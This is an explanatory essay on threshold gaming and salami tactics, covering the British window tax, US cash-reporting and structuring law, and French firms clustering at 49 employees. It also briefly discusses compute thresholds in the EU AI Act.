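# Threshold gaming and salami tactics: how actors keep harm just below the point that triggers a response

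## Why a published threshold invites avoidance

Many laws and policies apply only above a stated size. In the United States, banks must report cash deposits of more than 10,000 dollars. French employers take on new duties when they reach 50 staff, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Union do so once they have trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. People who know the threshold can arrange to stay under it, as they did under Britain's window tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851. Under the 1747 rates, a household paid nothing for nine windows or fewer but 6 pence each for ten, so the tenth window cost 60 pence.

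Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, collected local tax records for 496 homes from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow, when the tax began at ten windows. They found that 18.8 percent of the homes had nine windows, against 4.2 percent with eight and 4.2 percent with ten. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. Among 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4 percent had seven windows, against 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. The later houses were in other counties, so local building habits may explain part of the difference, but habit is unlikely to explain why both peaks fall exactly one window below a tax line. Parliament extended the tax to houses with seven windows in 1766, and the number of such houses in England and Wales fell by nearly two thirds, according to the historian M. Dorothy George, whom Oates and Schwab quote.

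A *threshold* is the stated value of a measured quantity at which a rule begins to apply, such as the tenth window. A *trigger* is a stated condition that obliges someone to respond once it is met. Crossing a threshold is often the trigger, but a trigger may contain no number. For example, an "armed attack" can oblige an ally to help. *Threshold gaming* means changing one's conduct, or how it is measured, to stay below a threshold while keeping most of what the rule is meant to limit. Parliament wanted to tax wealth and used windows as a sign of it, so a rich household that bricked up its tenth window avoided the tax while keeping its wealth.

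The window tax had a *notch*, a threshold at which a cost or duty jumps instead of rising gradually. With an income tax bracket, by contrast, someone who earns a dollar over the limit usually pays the higher rate on that dollar alone. Notches produce *bunching*, an excess of cases just below the threshold, often with a gap just above it.

### Four ways of staying under the line

The simplest way for a firm or household to avoid a threshold is to actually do less, so that it ends up just under the line. It has to know the threshold in advance, control the quantity precisely enough to land just below it, and lose less by cutting back than it would by complying. American factories still do this. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant becomes a "major source", with stricter standards and closer enforcement, once its potential to emit a pollutant reaches 100 tons a year, or 25 or 10 tons in some areas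 with bad air. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) examined permit records for 46,348 facilities and found plants clustered just below all three thresholds. The paper's preliminary model estimates that, where the threshold is 100 tons, the smallest plant that accepts major-source status has potential emissions of about 124 tons. Potential to emit is an engineering estimate based on the plant's design, control equipment and permitted hours, so a plant can stay under the threshold by accepting shorter hours as well as by being built smaller.

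Splitting means dividing an activity into pieces that each fall below the threshold, without reducing its total size. It works if the pieces together keep the value of the whole and nobody adds them up. The window tax prevented this in blocks of flats. *The Window Tax* (Schwab and Oates, 2014), an earlier version of the same study, explains that assessors treated a building with two six-window flats as a house with twelve windows. The drawback was that poor tenants ended up in taxed buildings although each family had few windows, and landlords responded by bricking up windows.

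Misreporting changes only the record, and it requires some influence over the measurement and a low risk of being checked. Before 1747 householders evaded the window tax by boarding up windows until the collector had left, storing a few sacks of grain in a living room so that it would pass for something else, and bribing assessors. Parliament responded with a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice, which was 20 to 40 times the tax on it. A purer case comes from French conscription records, which Oates and Schwab cite from the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler. The army's minimum height was 1.57 meters, and the records show too few men in the three centimeters above that line and too many below it. Men can't choose their height, so the surplus must come from the measuring.

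*Salami tactics* are the pursuit of a large gain through a series of steps, each too small to provoke a response. The threshold is often the point at which an opponent is willing to act, rather than one set by statute. Suppose a response would do the opponent 60 units of harm and each step does 10. No single step is worth resisting, but ten steps do 100 units of harm. The tactic depends on the opponent comparing each step only with the position just before it. An opponent who can commit to judging the steps as one series has a reason to resist early.

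### The arithmetic of stopping short and of splitting

Suppose a rule imposes a fixed cost of 60 on anyone whose size exceeds 100, and each unit of size is worth 10. Someone who would otherwise reach 104 would gain 40 from the last four units but lose 60, so they do better to stop at 100. At 106 the gain equals the cost, and at 110 the gain is larger. In general, if crossing costs *F* and each unit is worth *v*, stopping at the threshold is better for anyone who would otherwise end up fewer than *F*/*v* units over it, which is six units here. Everyone who would have been between 101 and 105 is therefore at 100, which creates a cluster at the threshold and a gap just above it.

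Actors stop at the threshold because crossing it triggers the whole cost at once. If the authority replaced the fixed cost of 60 with a charge of 2 on each unit above 100, each of those units would still bring in 8, so nobody would stop at 100. If it instead raised the fixed cost to 600, anyone who would otherwise have ended between 100 and 160 would stop at 100.

Real people follow this less exactly. Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households under a version of the 1747 rates, and none chose ten windows, whereas 4.2 percent of actual houses had ten. Bricking up a window takes money and trouble, and some families liked to show theirs off. About 16 percent of the simulated households cut back to nine windows because of the tax. This was a waste, because they lived in darker houses and the state collected nothing from them.

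Splitting is worthwhile for much larger totals than stopping short. Suppose the rule applies to each transaction separately, and each extra transaction costs 5 in trouble and fees. Someone with a total of 300 can make three transactions of 100, spending 10 on the two extra ones to save 60. Splitting remains worthwhile up to twelve transactions, where the eleven extra ones cost 55, so it covers totals of up to 1,200, whereas stopping short was worthwhile only up to 105. Even someone at 104 would rather split, at a cost of 5, than give up four units worth 40. A limit applied to each transaction separately therefore catches only people who cannot split cheaply or do not know that they can.

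Both calculations treat the decision as a single event, but firms grow over years, and a firm that holds back this year starts the next one from a lower base. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) use a simple model of this in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*. Each year a small firm becomes large with probability *q* and a large firm becomes small with probability *h*, so in the long run the share of large firms is *q*/(*q* + *h*). If a threshold deters a fraction *p* of the firms that would have crossed, the share falls to (1 − *p*)*q*/((1 − *p*)*q* + *h*). For example, if *q* and *h* are both 0.1 and the threshold deters one crossing in five, the share falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

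From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms with annual capital depreciation above 50,500 euros paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that line. Jysmä and colleagues estimate that this jump in the rate left 18 percent fewer firms above the line than there would otherwise have been, and that the shortfall extended to firms more than eight times over it. They used data from before the jump was abolished to predict how firms would be distributed without it, and the distribution after the abolition closely matched their prediction. Counting cases just below a line can therefore miss most of the effect.

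Bunching just below a threshold can raise or lower total harm. Suppose a rule cuts the harm from each unit of output from 3 to 2, and firms that produce 100 units or fewer are exempt. A firm that shrinks from 120 units to 100 raises total harm from 240 to 300, while a firm that shrinks from 160 units to 100 lowers it from 320 to 300. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) uses a general model that also counts the value of the lost output and the cost of compliance. He finds that the incentive to shrink below an exemption can be too weak as well as too strong.

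### Why authorities still publish numbers

Governments know about bunching but still set thresholds, for good reasons. An OECD review cited by Jysmä and colleagues counted more than 2,500 policies for small and medium-sized firms in member countries, most of them tied to a measure of firm size.

The usual account of published thresholds starts with a distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or official gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to determine the right number in advance. Standards take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess what an adjudicator will decide, and the adjudicator then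 has to decide it. A rule is therefore much more efficient when the same question comes up thousands of times a year, since the authority sets the number once instead of judging each case. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires of them.

The window tax shows how valuable it can be for a rule to be easy to enforce. Under its predecessor, the hearth tax of 1662, collectors entered people's homes to count fireplaces, and people hated it. Assessors could count windows from the street. Counting windows also left them less discretion. Two houses with ten windows each owed the same tax, whoever lived in them, whereas a duty to pay "according to wealth" would have given officials who already took bribes far more opportunities to do so. Firms can also exploit a standard, since a firm that alone knows what a precaution would cost can always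 claim that it would cost too much. A vague duty can also deter harmless conduct, because people cannot tell how close they are to breaching it.

Even if all the arithmetic above is right, a fixed threshold can still work well where stopping short is the only way to avoid it and harm rises with size. In the example, those who stop short escape the rule but give up what they would have had over the line, and everyone well above it complies without an argument. If the serious harm begins at 500, the authority has lost very little. The case for a fixed threshold weakens as splitting gets easier, and it fails if a few cases just under the line can do most of the damage.

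Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. Lawmakers can write a rule with many conditions, all set in advance. A single number is the simplest kind of rule, so its defects alone do not justify leaving everything to judgment. Even the simplest rule needs some interpretation. In 1848, for example, a Cambridge professor was still paying window tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.

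### Gaming, outgrown thresholds and uncounted harms

When something dangerous falls below a threshold, gaming is only one possible explanation. The threshold may be *outgrown*, meaning that technology has changed and dangerous cases now fall below the line without anyone trying to avoid it. Or the threshold may never have measured that kind of harm. Adam Smith saw this last problem in the window tax. A country house that rented for 10 pounds could have more windows than a London house that rented for 500, so the tax missed much of the wealth in London even if no Londoner had bricked up a window. An authority can respond to gaming by adding up the pieces or penalizing the scheme, and to an outgrown threshold by changing the number, but neither remedy works for a harm that the threshold doesn't measure.

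Under AI law, deliberate avoidance can be hard to tell apart from ordinary development. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe several ways a capable model could escape that threshold. Small models may become as capable as large ones. Developers may use a large model to train a small one that performs nearly as well. They may also spread training over many devices, which makes the total hard to measure. Yew and colleagues discuss all three as "FLOP-gaming" (a FLOP is one such operation), but small models would keep improving without the Act because they are cheaper to run. Yew and colleagues include a behavior if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and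 makes economic sense. A developer's behavior could meet all three criteria even if the developer never considered the Act. They also say that little actual avoidance had been documented because the law was so new.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the explanations apart:

- Deliberate gaming should leave a pile that appears when the rule does, follows the line when the line moves, as the window counts did, and fades after repeal. It may also leave documents that give the threshold as the reason, or choices that make no sense without it.
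- An outgrown threshold should show a broad drift of capable or dangerous cases toward lower values, with no special crowding at the line, and the same drift among developers whom the rule does not cover.
- If the measure never counted the harm, serious cases should turn up at many values of it, above the line as well as below, and a lower line would bring in many harmless cases for each harmful one it caught.

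These tests can fail. Bunching is good evidence that people are responding to a rule, but its absence proves little, because someone who splits a total of 300 into six pieces of 50 leaves nothing near a threshold of 100. A choice can also have more than one cause, as when better methods make a smaller model possible and a developer then chooses it to stay below the threshold. Researchers could count hundreds of houses under the window tax, but only a few companies train the largest AI models, so a histogram of those models shows very little. The evidence then has to come from documents, timing and whether a design had any other purpose.

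## Cash deposits kept under 10,000 dollars

Banks in the United States must send the Treasury a *currency transaction report* when a customer deposits or withdraws more than 10,000 dollars in cash in one day. The report gives the person's name, address and taxpayer number. Casinos and money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, must do the same. A report does not imply wrongdoing, but it goes into a database at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, where police and tax investigators can search for a suspect's name. People avoid the rule mainly by splitting large sums into smaller transactions.

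The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 provided for currency transaction reports but left the threshold to the Treasury, which set it at 10,000 dollars in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about 72,880 dollars in 2023. Institutions filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. Had the threshold risen with prices, they would have filed at least 90 percent fewer in every year since 2014. Because the threshold has fallen in real terms, more and more harmless transactions exceed it.

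### Adding up a day's cash

To counter splitting, the Treasury in 1987 added an *aggregation rule*, which requires related actions to be added together before the total is compared with the threshold. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than 10,000 dollars in one business day. The bank must include all its branches in the country and total cash in and cash out separately. For example, if a bank knows that a shop paid in 6,000 dollars at one branch and 5,000 at another on the same day, it must report the deposits. If the shop instead paid in 6,000 dollars and withdrew 5,000, the rule would not require a report, because neither total is over 10,000 dollars.

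The rule covers one institution and one business day, and only what the institution knows. A longer period would catch more splitting, but also more shopkeepers who bank their takings every evening. Even the one-day rule is a burden, because a teller who takes in a small sum cannot tell whether the same person will be back later that day. One large bank told GAO that it therefore records who is at the counter from 500 dollars upward, while three others collect no such information below 10,000. Another bank had seen single reports with more than 750 parties. Officials at several law enforcement agencies said that such reports can lump together unrelated transactions and are hard to use.

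### The crime of structuring

For years it was unclear whether a customer who split a deposit had broken the law, because only the bank had a duty to report. Several federal appeals courts held that splitting was not a crime, which hindered cases against people who laundered drug money, according to *2033. Structuring*, an archived page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. In October 1986 Congress made it an offense to split transactions to evade the reports, which lawyers call *structuring*. The law is an anti-avoidance rule, meaning it penalizes arranging one's affairs to stay under a threshold, whatever form the arrangement takes.

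The offense of structuring covers cash transactions that the aggregation rule does not. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), structuring can involve any amount of cash, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. Someone can therefore commit it without going over 10,000 dollars at any bank on any day. The conduct is criminal because its purpose is to evade the reporting requirement, but the 1986 law left it unclear how much a defendant had to know.

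Waldemar Ratzlaf's case settled that question for a few months. In October 1988 he ran up a debt of 160,000 dollars playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back a week later with 100,000 dollars in cash, and an official told him the casino would have to report any cash payment over 10,000 dollars. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks, each for less than 10,000 dollars. A jury convicted him of structuring. Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty to report and had meant to keep them from reporting, but argued that he had not known that splitting the transactions was itself illegal.

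In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Ratzlaf by five votes to four. The criminal penalties applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. The structuring section already required an intent to evade the reports, so the majority reasoned that "willfully" must also require knowledge that structuring was unlawful. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, called structuring "not inevitably nefarious" and gave the example of a small business owner who brings 9,500 dollars to the bank twice a week, rather than a larger sum once, to reduce her risk of a tax audit. Other people, she wrote, might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. She also cited the Stamp Act of 1862, which put a two-cent duty on checks of 20 dollars or more. In 1873 the Court had accepted that a person could lawfully pay a 20-dollar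 debt with two 10-dollar checks.

Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought the ordinary principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse should apply. He argued that anyone who splits tens of thousands of dollars to prevent a report already knows that the government regulates cash, and so has had fair warning. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had ruled on the question agreed with him. He also warned that the decision would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority replied that juries could infer what a defendant knew from what he did.

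Blackmun was right in the short run. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what suspects knew about the law, and many people with earlier convictions petitioned the courts. In September 1994 Congress removed the willfulness requirement. Since then the government has had to prove only that the defendant split transactions, knew that banks must report cash over 10,000 dollars and intended to prevent a report. The business owner in Ginsburg's example, who makes two trips a week, would now be committing a federal crime. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving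 more than 100,000 dollars in a year.

A well-known threshold makes it easier for prosecutors to prove that someone split up cash deposits to avoid a report. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that raising the threshold could hinder money laundering cases because it would be harder to prove that a suspect knew the new limit.

### A second report for suspicious patterns

In 1992 Congress authorized the Treasury to require a different kind of report that depends on a bank's judgment. *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to file a *suspicious activity report* when transactions total at least 5,000 dollars and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve criminal proceeds, have no apparent lawful purpose or are designed to evade the reporting rules. The bank must not tell the customer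 about the report. A person who keeps every deposit below 10,000 dollars can therefore avoid a routine report but trigger a more damaging one, which includes a written account of the behavior, and never find out.

In Kaplow's terms, this backs a rule with a standard, since customers can only guess what a bank will find suspicious. Many of the investigators GAO interviewed said the limit is valuable partly because it pushes criminals into behavior that banks notice. In each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, financial institutions noted more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring. Law enforcement agencies opened reports of structuring through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022.

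A deposit just under the limit is weak evidence of structuring by itself. A restaurant that takes in about 9,000 dollars a week will deposit about that much each week, whatever the law is. Customers can also commit the offense almost by reflex. Many bank representatives told GAO that some people cancel a large transaction or break it up when asked for their details, which may be structuring and then obliges the bank to report them. In October 2025 FinCEN and four banking regulators told institutions that transactions at or near 10,000 dollars do not require a suspicious activity report unless there is reason to suspect evasion. Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley called the time and money spent on reporting legitimate businesses for structuring inefficient and unnecessary, according to *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

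### How much splitting nobody sees

Institutions filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 20.6 million and 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is one of the main users of these reports. In 66.8 percent of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, at least one currency transaction report concerned a main subject, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). Of those investigations, 89.1 percent had at least one such report that combined several transactions from the same day. The median amounts were 12,000 dollars for cash paid in and 12,543 dollars for cash taken out. The IRS cites these medians in discussing the effect of raising the limit to 20,000 dollars, which would eliminate reports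 of that size.

Investigators may have found a suspect without using the reports filed about that person. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations began with a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. Of those, 89.3 percent began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 percent with a currency transaction report. So about one in ten IRS investigations began because a bank reported a suspicion, and about one in a hundred because of a report triggered by the 10,000-dollar limit. The large share of combined reports shows that the aggregation rule matters to investigators, but it does not show that customers were trying to avoid a report, since a gas station that deposits its morning and evening takings separately produces the same kind of report.

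None of these figures shows how much structuring goes undetected. When someone splits cash successfully, the bank files no currency transaction report, and if it suspects nothing, it files no suspicious activity report. If suspicious activity reports increase, customers may be splitting cash more often or banks may be noticing it more often. Software vendors told GAO that automated systems are better than tellers at finding related transactions. The IRS percentages are also biased because they describe people the agency had already decided to investigate.

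Researchers could detect avoidance of the window tax because the records covered houses on both sides of the threshold. The Treasury has records of cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, but below that amount it has mainly those that a bank found suspicious. To estimate how much avoidance goes undetected, someone would need a random sample of cash transactions of every size, linked across banks, and would then have to work out why people chose those amounts. A cluster just below 10,000 dollars would include honest businesses and miss anyone who split their cash into much smaller amounts. Six of the 13 banks and credit unions that GAO interviewed said that sending FinCEN data on all cash transactions, without a separate report, would ease their burden more than any other change. That would supply the missing data, but it would also give the government a record of every cash deposit, and most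 of the privacy groups and think tanks GAO interviewed already object to what it collects.

### Seizing legally earned money

Because structuring is defined by its purpose, it can be a crime even when every dollar was earned honestly. The government can also take the money through civil forfeiture, which doesn't require a conviction. Agents need probable cause to seize the funds, and the government can keep them only if it shows that structuring more likely than not occurred.

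The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined a random sample of the agency's investigations from fiscal 2012 to 2014 in which agents had seized money through the civil process, mainly for structuring. It published the results in 2017 as *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*. The auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 investigations. In 252 of them, or 91 percent, they found no illegal source and no link to other illegal activity. Most of the owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept 17.1 million dollars.

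Agents relied mainly on the pattern of transactions to justify a seizure, and they usually interviewed the owner only afterward. In 54 investigations the owner had a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the IRS had considered it. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures followed by a negotiated settlement. Only one of the 252 cases reached a judge's decision, and that owner won because the government had filed too late. Agencies that helped with a case, including local police, could request up to 80 percent of the proceeds, which gave them a reason to prefer cases that settled quickly.

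The 91 percent figure covers civil seizures, so it does not measure what share of all structuring involves honest money. Some of the 231 owners may also have hidden income that nobody proved. TIGTA thought the pattern in many cases was compelling and might indicate tax avoidance. But the IRS had described the program as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises, and its files rarely showed that the program was doing so. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Richard Weber, then head of IRS Criminal Investigation, replied that the agency had never broken the law, since the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of funds.

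In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing money from legal sources for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, and they fell to 22 in fiscal 2015. The agency later wrote to former owners and invited them to ask for their money back. Fort (2018) told Congress in *Written Testimony of John D. Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation* that it received 464 petitions and returned about 9.9 million dollars in 174 cases that it could decide itself. The agency also recommended that the Department of Justice grant 194 other petitions.

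Congress turned much of this policy into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime. Owners also have a right to a prompt court hearing. The Act did not change the criminal offense, so a person can still go to prison for structuring legally earned money.

### Lower limits in some places, and a push for a higher one

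Since 2025 the Treasury has lowered the limit in a few areas, while members of Congress have pressed it to raise the national one. The Bank Secrecy Act lets the Treasury temporarily require extra reports from businesses in a particular area. In March 2025 the Treasury's FinCEN set a limit of 200 dollars for money services businesses in areas near the southwest border, as part of a campaign against drug cartels. After lawsuits, FinCEN raised the limit to 1,000 dollars that September and applied the order to new areas, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus On Escalating AML Enforcement* (2026). In January 2026 FinCEN ordered banks and money services businesses in two Minnesota counties to report certain transactions of 3,000 dollars or more, to find benefits fraud.

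The ban on structuring covers these orders too. A lower limit makes splitting more work, because someone with 9,000 dollars doesn't have to split it under the national limit but needs at least nine transactions under a limit of 1,000. It also means that many ordinary payments must be reported, and people can avoid a local order by taking their cash elsewhere.

The main argument for a higher national limit is that most reports go unread. GAO found that during fiscal 2023, law enforcement agencies opened fewer than 3 percent of the currency transaction reports from the previous ten years. A limit of 20,000 dollars would have cut that year's filings by 65 percent. From a survey of law enforcement agencies, GAO also estimated that 90 percent could have used suspicious activity reports instead, although some would have worked less efficiently. Anthony (2026) would go further in *28.7 Million Reports,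 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that the reports mostly help once the police already have a suspect, when they could ask a judge for a warrant.

An estimated 76 percent of law enforcement agencies told GAO that a higher limit would harm their ability to fight crime. Low use of the reports is also poor evidence against a rule meant partly to deter. Some criminals avoid banks and others are caught splitting their deposits, so the routine reports are mostly about honest people. A higher limit would also make splitting easier. Moving 600,000 dollars takes at least 60 transactions when each must stay at or below 10,000 dollars, but only nine when the limit is 72,880. However, many small businesses would never come near the higher limit, so fewer would have a reason to split deposits or would appear to be doing so. How much detection would be lost depends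 on how often banks notice splitting now, which nobody has measured.

In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties urged FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the 10,000 dollar reporting limit. She answered that Treasury leaders were discussing it "at the highest levels" (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs*). A related rule proposal, however, had left the limit unchanged.

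## French firms that report 49 employees

French authorities count the employees of firms of every size, so economists can compare firms just above and below 50 employees, the point where many duties begin. In the years that the best-known studies cover, a firm that reached 50 had to set up and fund a works council, an elected staff body that management must consult. It also needed a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, had to send the Labor Ministry monthly details of its employment contracts, and faced a stricter procedure for mass layoffs.

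Firms' tax returns show a large spike at 49 employees. In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, an evaluation for the government policy institute France Stratégie, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) counted 1,213 firms that reported 49 employees for 2018 and only 537 that reported 50. The spike seems to show that hundreds of firms stop hiring at 49, and economists have used it to estimate what the duties cost.

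### From a spike to a cost

The method starts with the distribution that would exist without the threshold. Economists fit a smooth curve to the firms well below and well above the line and extend it across the gap, leaving out firms near the line because the rule may have moved them. They then count how many firms there are in excess of the curve just below the line and how many are missing just above it. Suppose that in an invented country the curve falls by two firms with each extra employee:

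| Employees | Firms predicted | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 49 | 96 | 276 | +180 |
| 50 | 94 | 24 | −70 |
| 51 | 92 | 32 | −60 |
| 52 | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| 53 | 88 | 68 | −20 |
| 54 | 86 | 86 | 0 |

The excess at 49 equals the shortfall from 50 to 53, so it looks as if 180 firms stopped at 49 when they would otherwise have had 50 to 53 employees. If each worker after the 49th would add 5,000 euros a year to profit, a firm that stops at 49 instead of 53 gives up 20,000 euros a year. Firms that would have had 54 employees would have given up 25,000 euros by stopping, and they crossed the threshold instead. Crossing therefore costs the most reluctant firms between 20,000 and 25,000 euros a year. If every firm faced that cost, none would remain at 50, 51 or 52. The firms that do may have lower costs, or may be there only briefly as they grow.

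In real firms, each extra worker usually adds less profit than the one before, so the calculation needs a model of production. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) built one in which better managers run larger firms. A manager of ability *α* with *n* workers produces *αn*ᶿ, where *θ* is below 1, so returns diminish. At a wage of *w*, profit is *αn*ᶿ − *wn* up to 49 workers. From 50 workers, it is *αn*ᶿ − *τwn* − *F*, where *τ* raises the cost of every worker and *F* is a fixed cost of having 50 or more.

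A fixed cost and a cost per worker change the distribution of firm sizes in different ways. In many countries firm sizes follow a power law, so the number of firms falls by a constant percentage for each 1 percent increase in size, which gives a straight line on logarithmic scales. A fixed cost creates a spike at 49 employees and a valley at sizes above it, but the line then returns to its old level because a fixed cost hardly affects a very large firm. A cost per worker makes every firm over the threshold smaller, so the line stays lower at all sizes beyond the valley.

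Garicano and colleagues used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, and based their main estimate on manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. They found both the spike and the lower line. Firms just below 50 employees were also unusually productive, as the model predicts if good managers are limiting their firms' size. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees reported 49 again the next year, while 4 percent of firms with 47 employees reported 47 again.

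The estimated cost per worker is equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. With the paper's values for the other parameters, this puts the line for larger firms about 9 percent below where it would otherwise be. The estimated fixed cost is negative, so the total cost at 50 employees is only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay, and it rises as the firm grows. The 2.3 percent estimate also depends on *θ*, which determines how fast returns diminish. Garicano and colleagues used 0.8, a value from earlier research. The tax would be 0.7 percent if *θ* were 0.9 and 5.9 percent if it were 0.5.

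### Why wages matter so much

Garicano and colleagues put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely. In the second case, wages fall because large firms want fewer workers, and small firms then hire the people large firms do not, so almost nobody ends up unemployed. Output falls by 0.02 percent of GDP, and nearly all of the 1.3 percent is the cost of complying, which Garicano and colleagues treat as waste.

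France has a high minimum wage and strong unions, so in the main estimate wages fall by only 70 percent of that amount, and about 140,000 jobs disappear as a result. Garicano and colleagues chose 70 percent to fit the gap between French and American unemployment. Two other methods gave 67 and 62 percent, with losses of 3.7 and 4.0 percent of GDP. More than half of the headline figure therefore comes from an assumption about the labor market that cannot be estimated from the spike.

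Treating compliance as waste is also debatable, because works councils and profit sharing are meant to benefit employees. Garicano and colleagues reply that if workers valued these things, they would accept lower pay at firms with 50 or more employees, but average pay does not drop at that threshold. They acknowledge that their figure leaves out wider benefits, such as lower public health costs if safety committees prevent accidents.

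### A spike in what firms declare

This assumes that firms reporting 49 employees on their tax returns really have 49. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) checked the declared figures against social security records, which list every job with its start and end dates. The tax form asks for the average number of employees on the last day of each quarter. When Askenazy and colleagues calculated that average from the job records for 2002 to 2015, the spike at 49 disappeared.

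Firms' declared headcounts rarely match their true headcounts exactly, even at firms with 30 or 40 employees, which have nothing to gain from a wrong answer. About half of firms declare too few employees, but that share jumps to about 70 percent at a true headcount of 50. Understating by exactly one employee becomes much more common at a true headcount of 50, by two at 51, by three at 52, and so on, each of which gives a declared figure of 49. The pattern is still visible among firms more than 20 employees above the threshold.

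Random errors in the job records could hide a real spike at 49 employees, but they would scatter firms in both directions, so that some would appear to have 48 employees and others 50. Askenazy and colleagues found the surplus only on the upper side, which random error does not explain.

Garicano and colleagues thought firms were unlikely to misreport their headcount, since employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy fines and even prison. According to Askenazy and colleagues, however, those penalties are for hiding workers or income. The headcount on the tax form generally has no effect on the tax due, so officials do not check it and a false figure brings no fine.

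The benefit to the firm is less obvious, because the works council and profit-sharing duties legally depend on a different number, the full-time equivalent workforce. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a shorter account of the same research, that outsiders cannot calculate that number. But the declared headcount is usually public through the commercial courts, and a union looking for firms that ought to have a works council has little other information to use.

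Compliance follows the headcount that firms declare. Among firms with a single site, the share that have a works council, or have at least tried to elect one, jumps from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount reaches 50. The share shows practically no jump when the true full-time equivalent reaches 50, and more than half of firms with a true figure of around 70 had sent the authorities no election report. Even workers who know the rules may struggle to enforce them. Askenazy and colleagues describe a case in which employees went to court in 2009 over profit sharing for 2005. France's highest civil court settled it in 2017 by accepting that the firm had employed 50.31 people in November 2004, not 49.98.

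Many of these firms are misreporting their headcount rather than keeping it below 50, so the spike at 49 is poor evidence that they have stopped growing. Firms that declared 49 employees added about as many real employees over the next year as firms that declared slightly more than 50. Askenazy and colleagues also followed firms that truly had 50 to 54 employees. Those that declared fewer than 50 later grew about as much as the rest, and ten years on they were almost as likely to declare 50 or more. But the firms that under-declared had grown much faster beforehand, so the two groups were not alike. The comparison also leaves out any firm that really did stay below 50 to avoid the duties.

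The duties cost firms money. Profit is about 1,100 euros per employee lower at firms that declare 50 or more employees, or about 55,000 euros for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about 40,000 euros of this to works councils and profit sharing. Much of that money goes to employees, so the country loses less than the owners do.

### The reply

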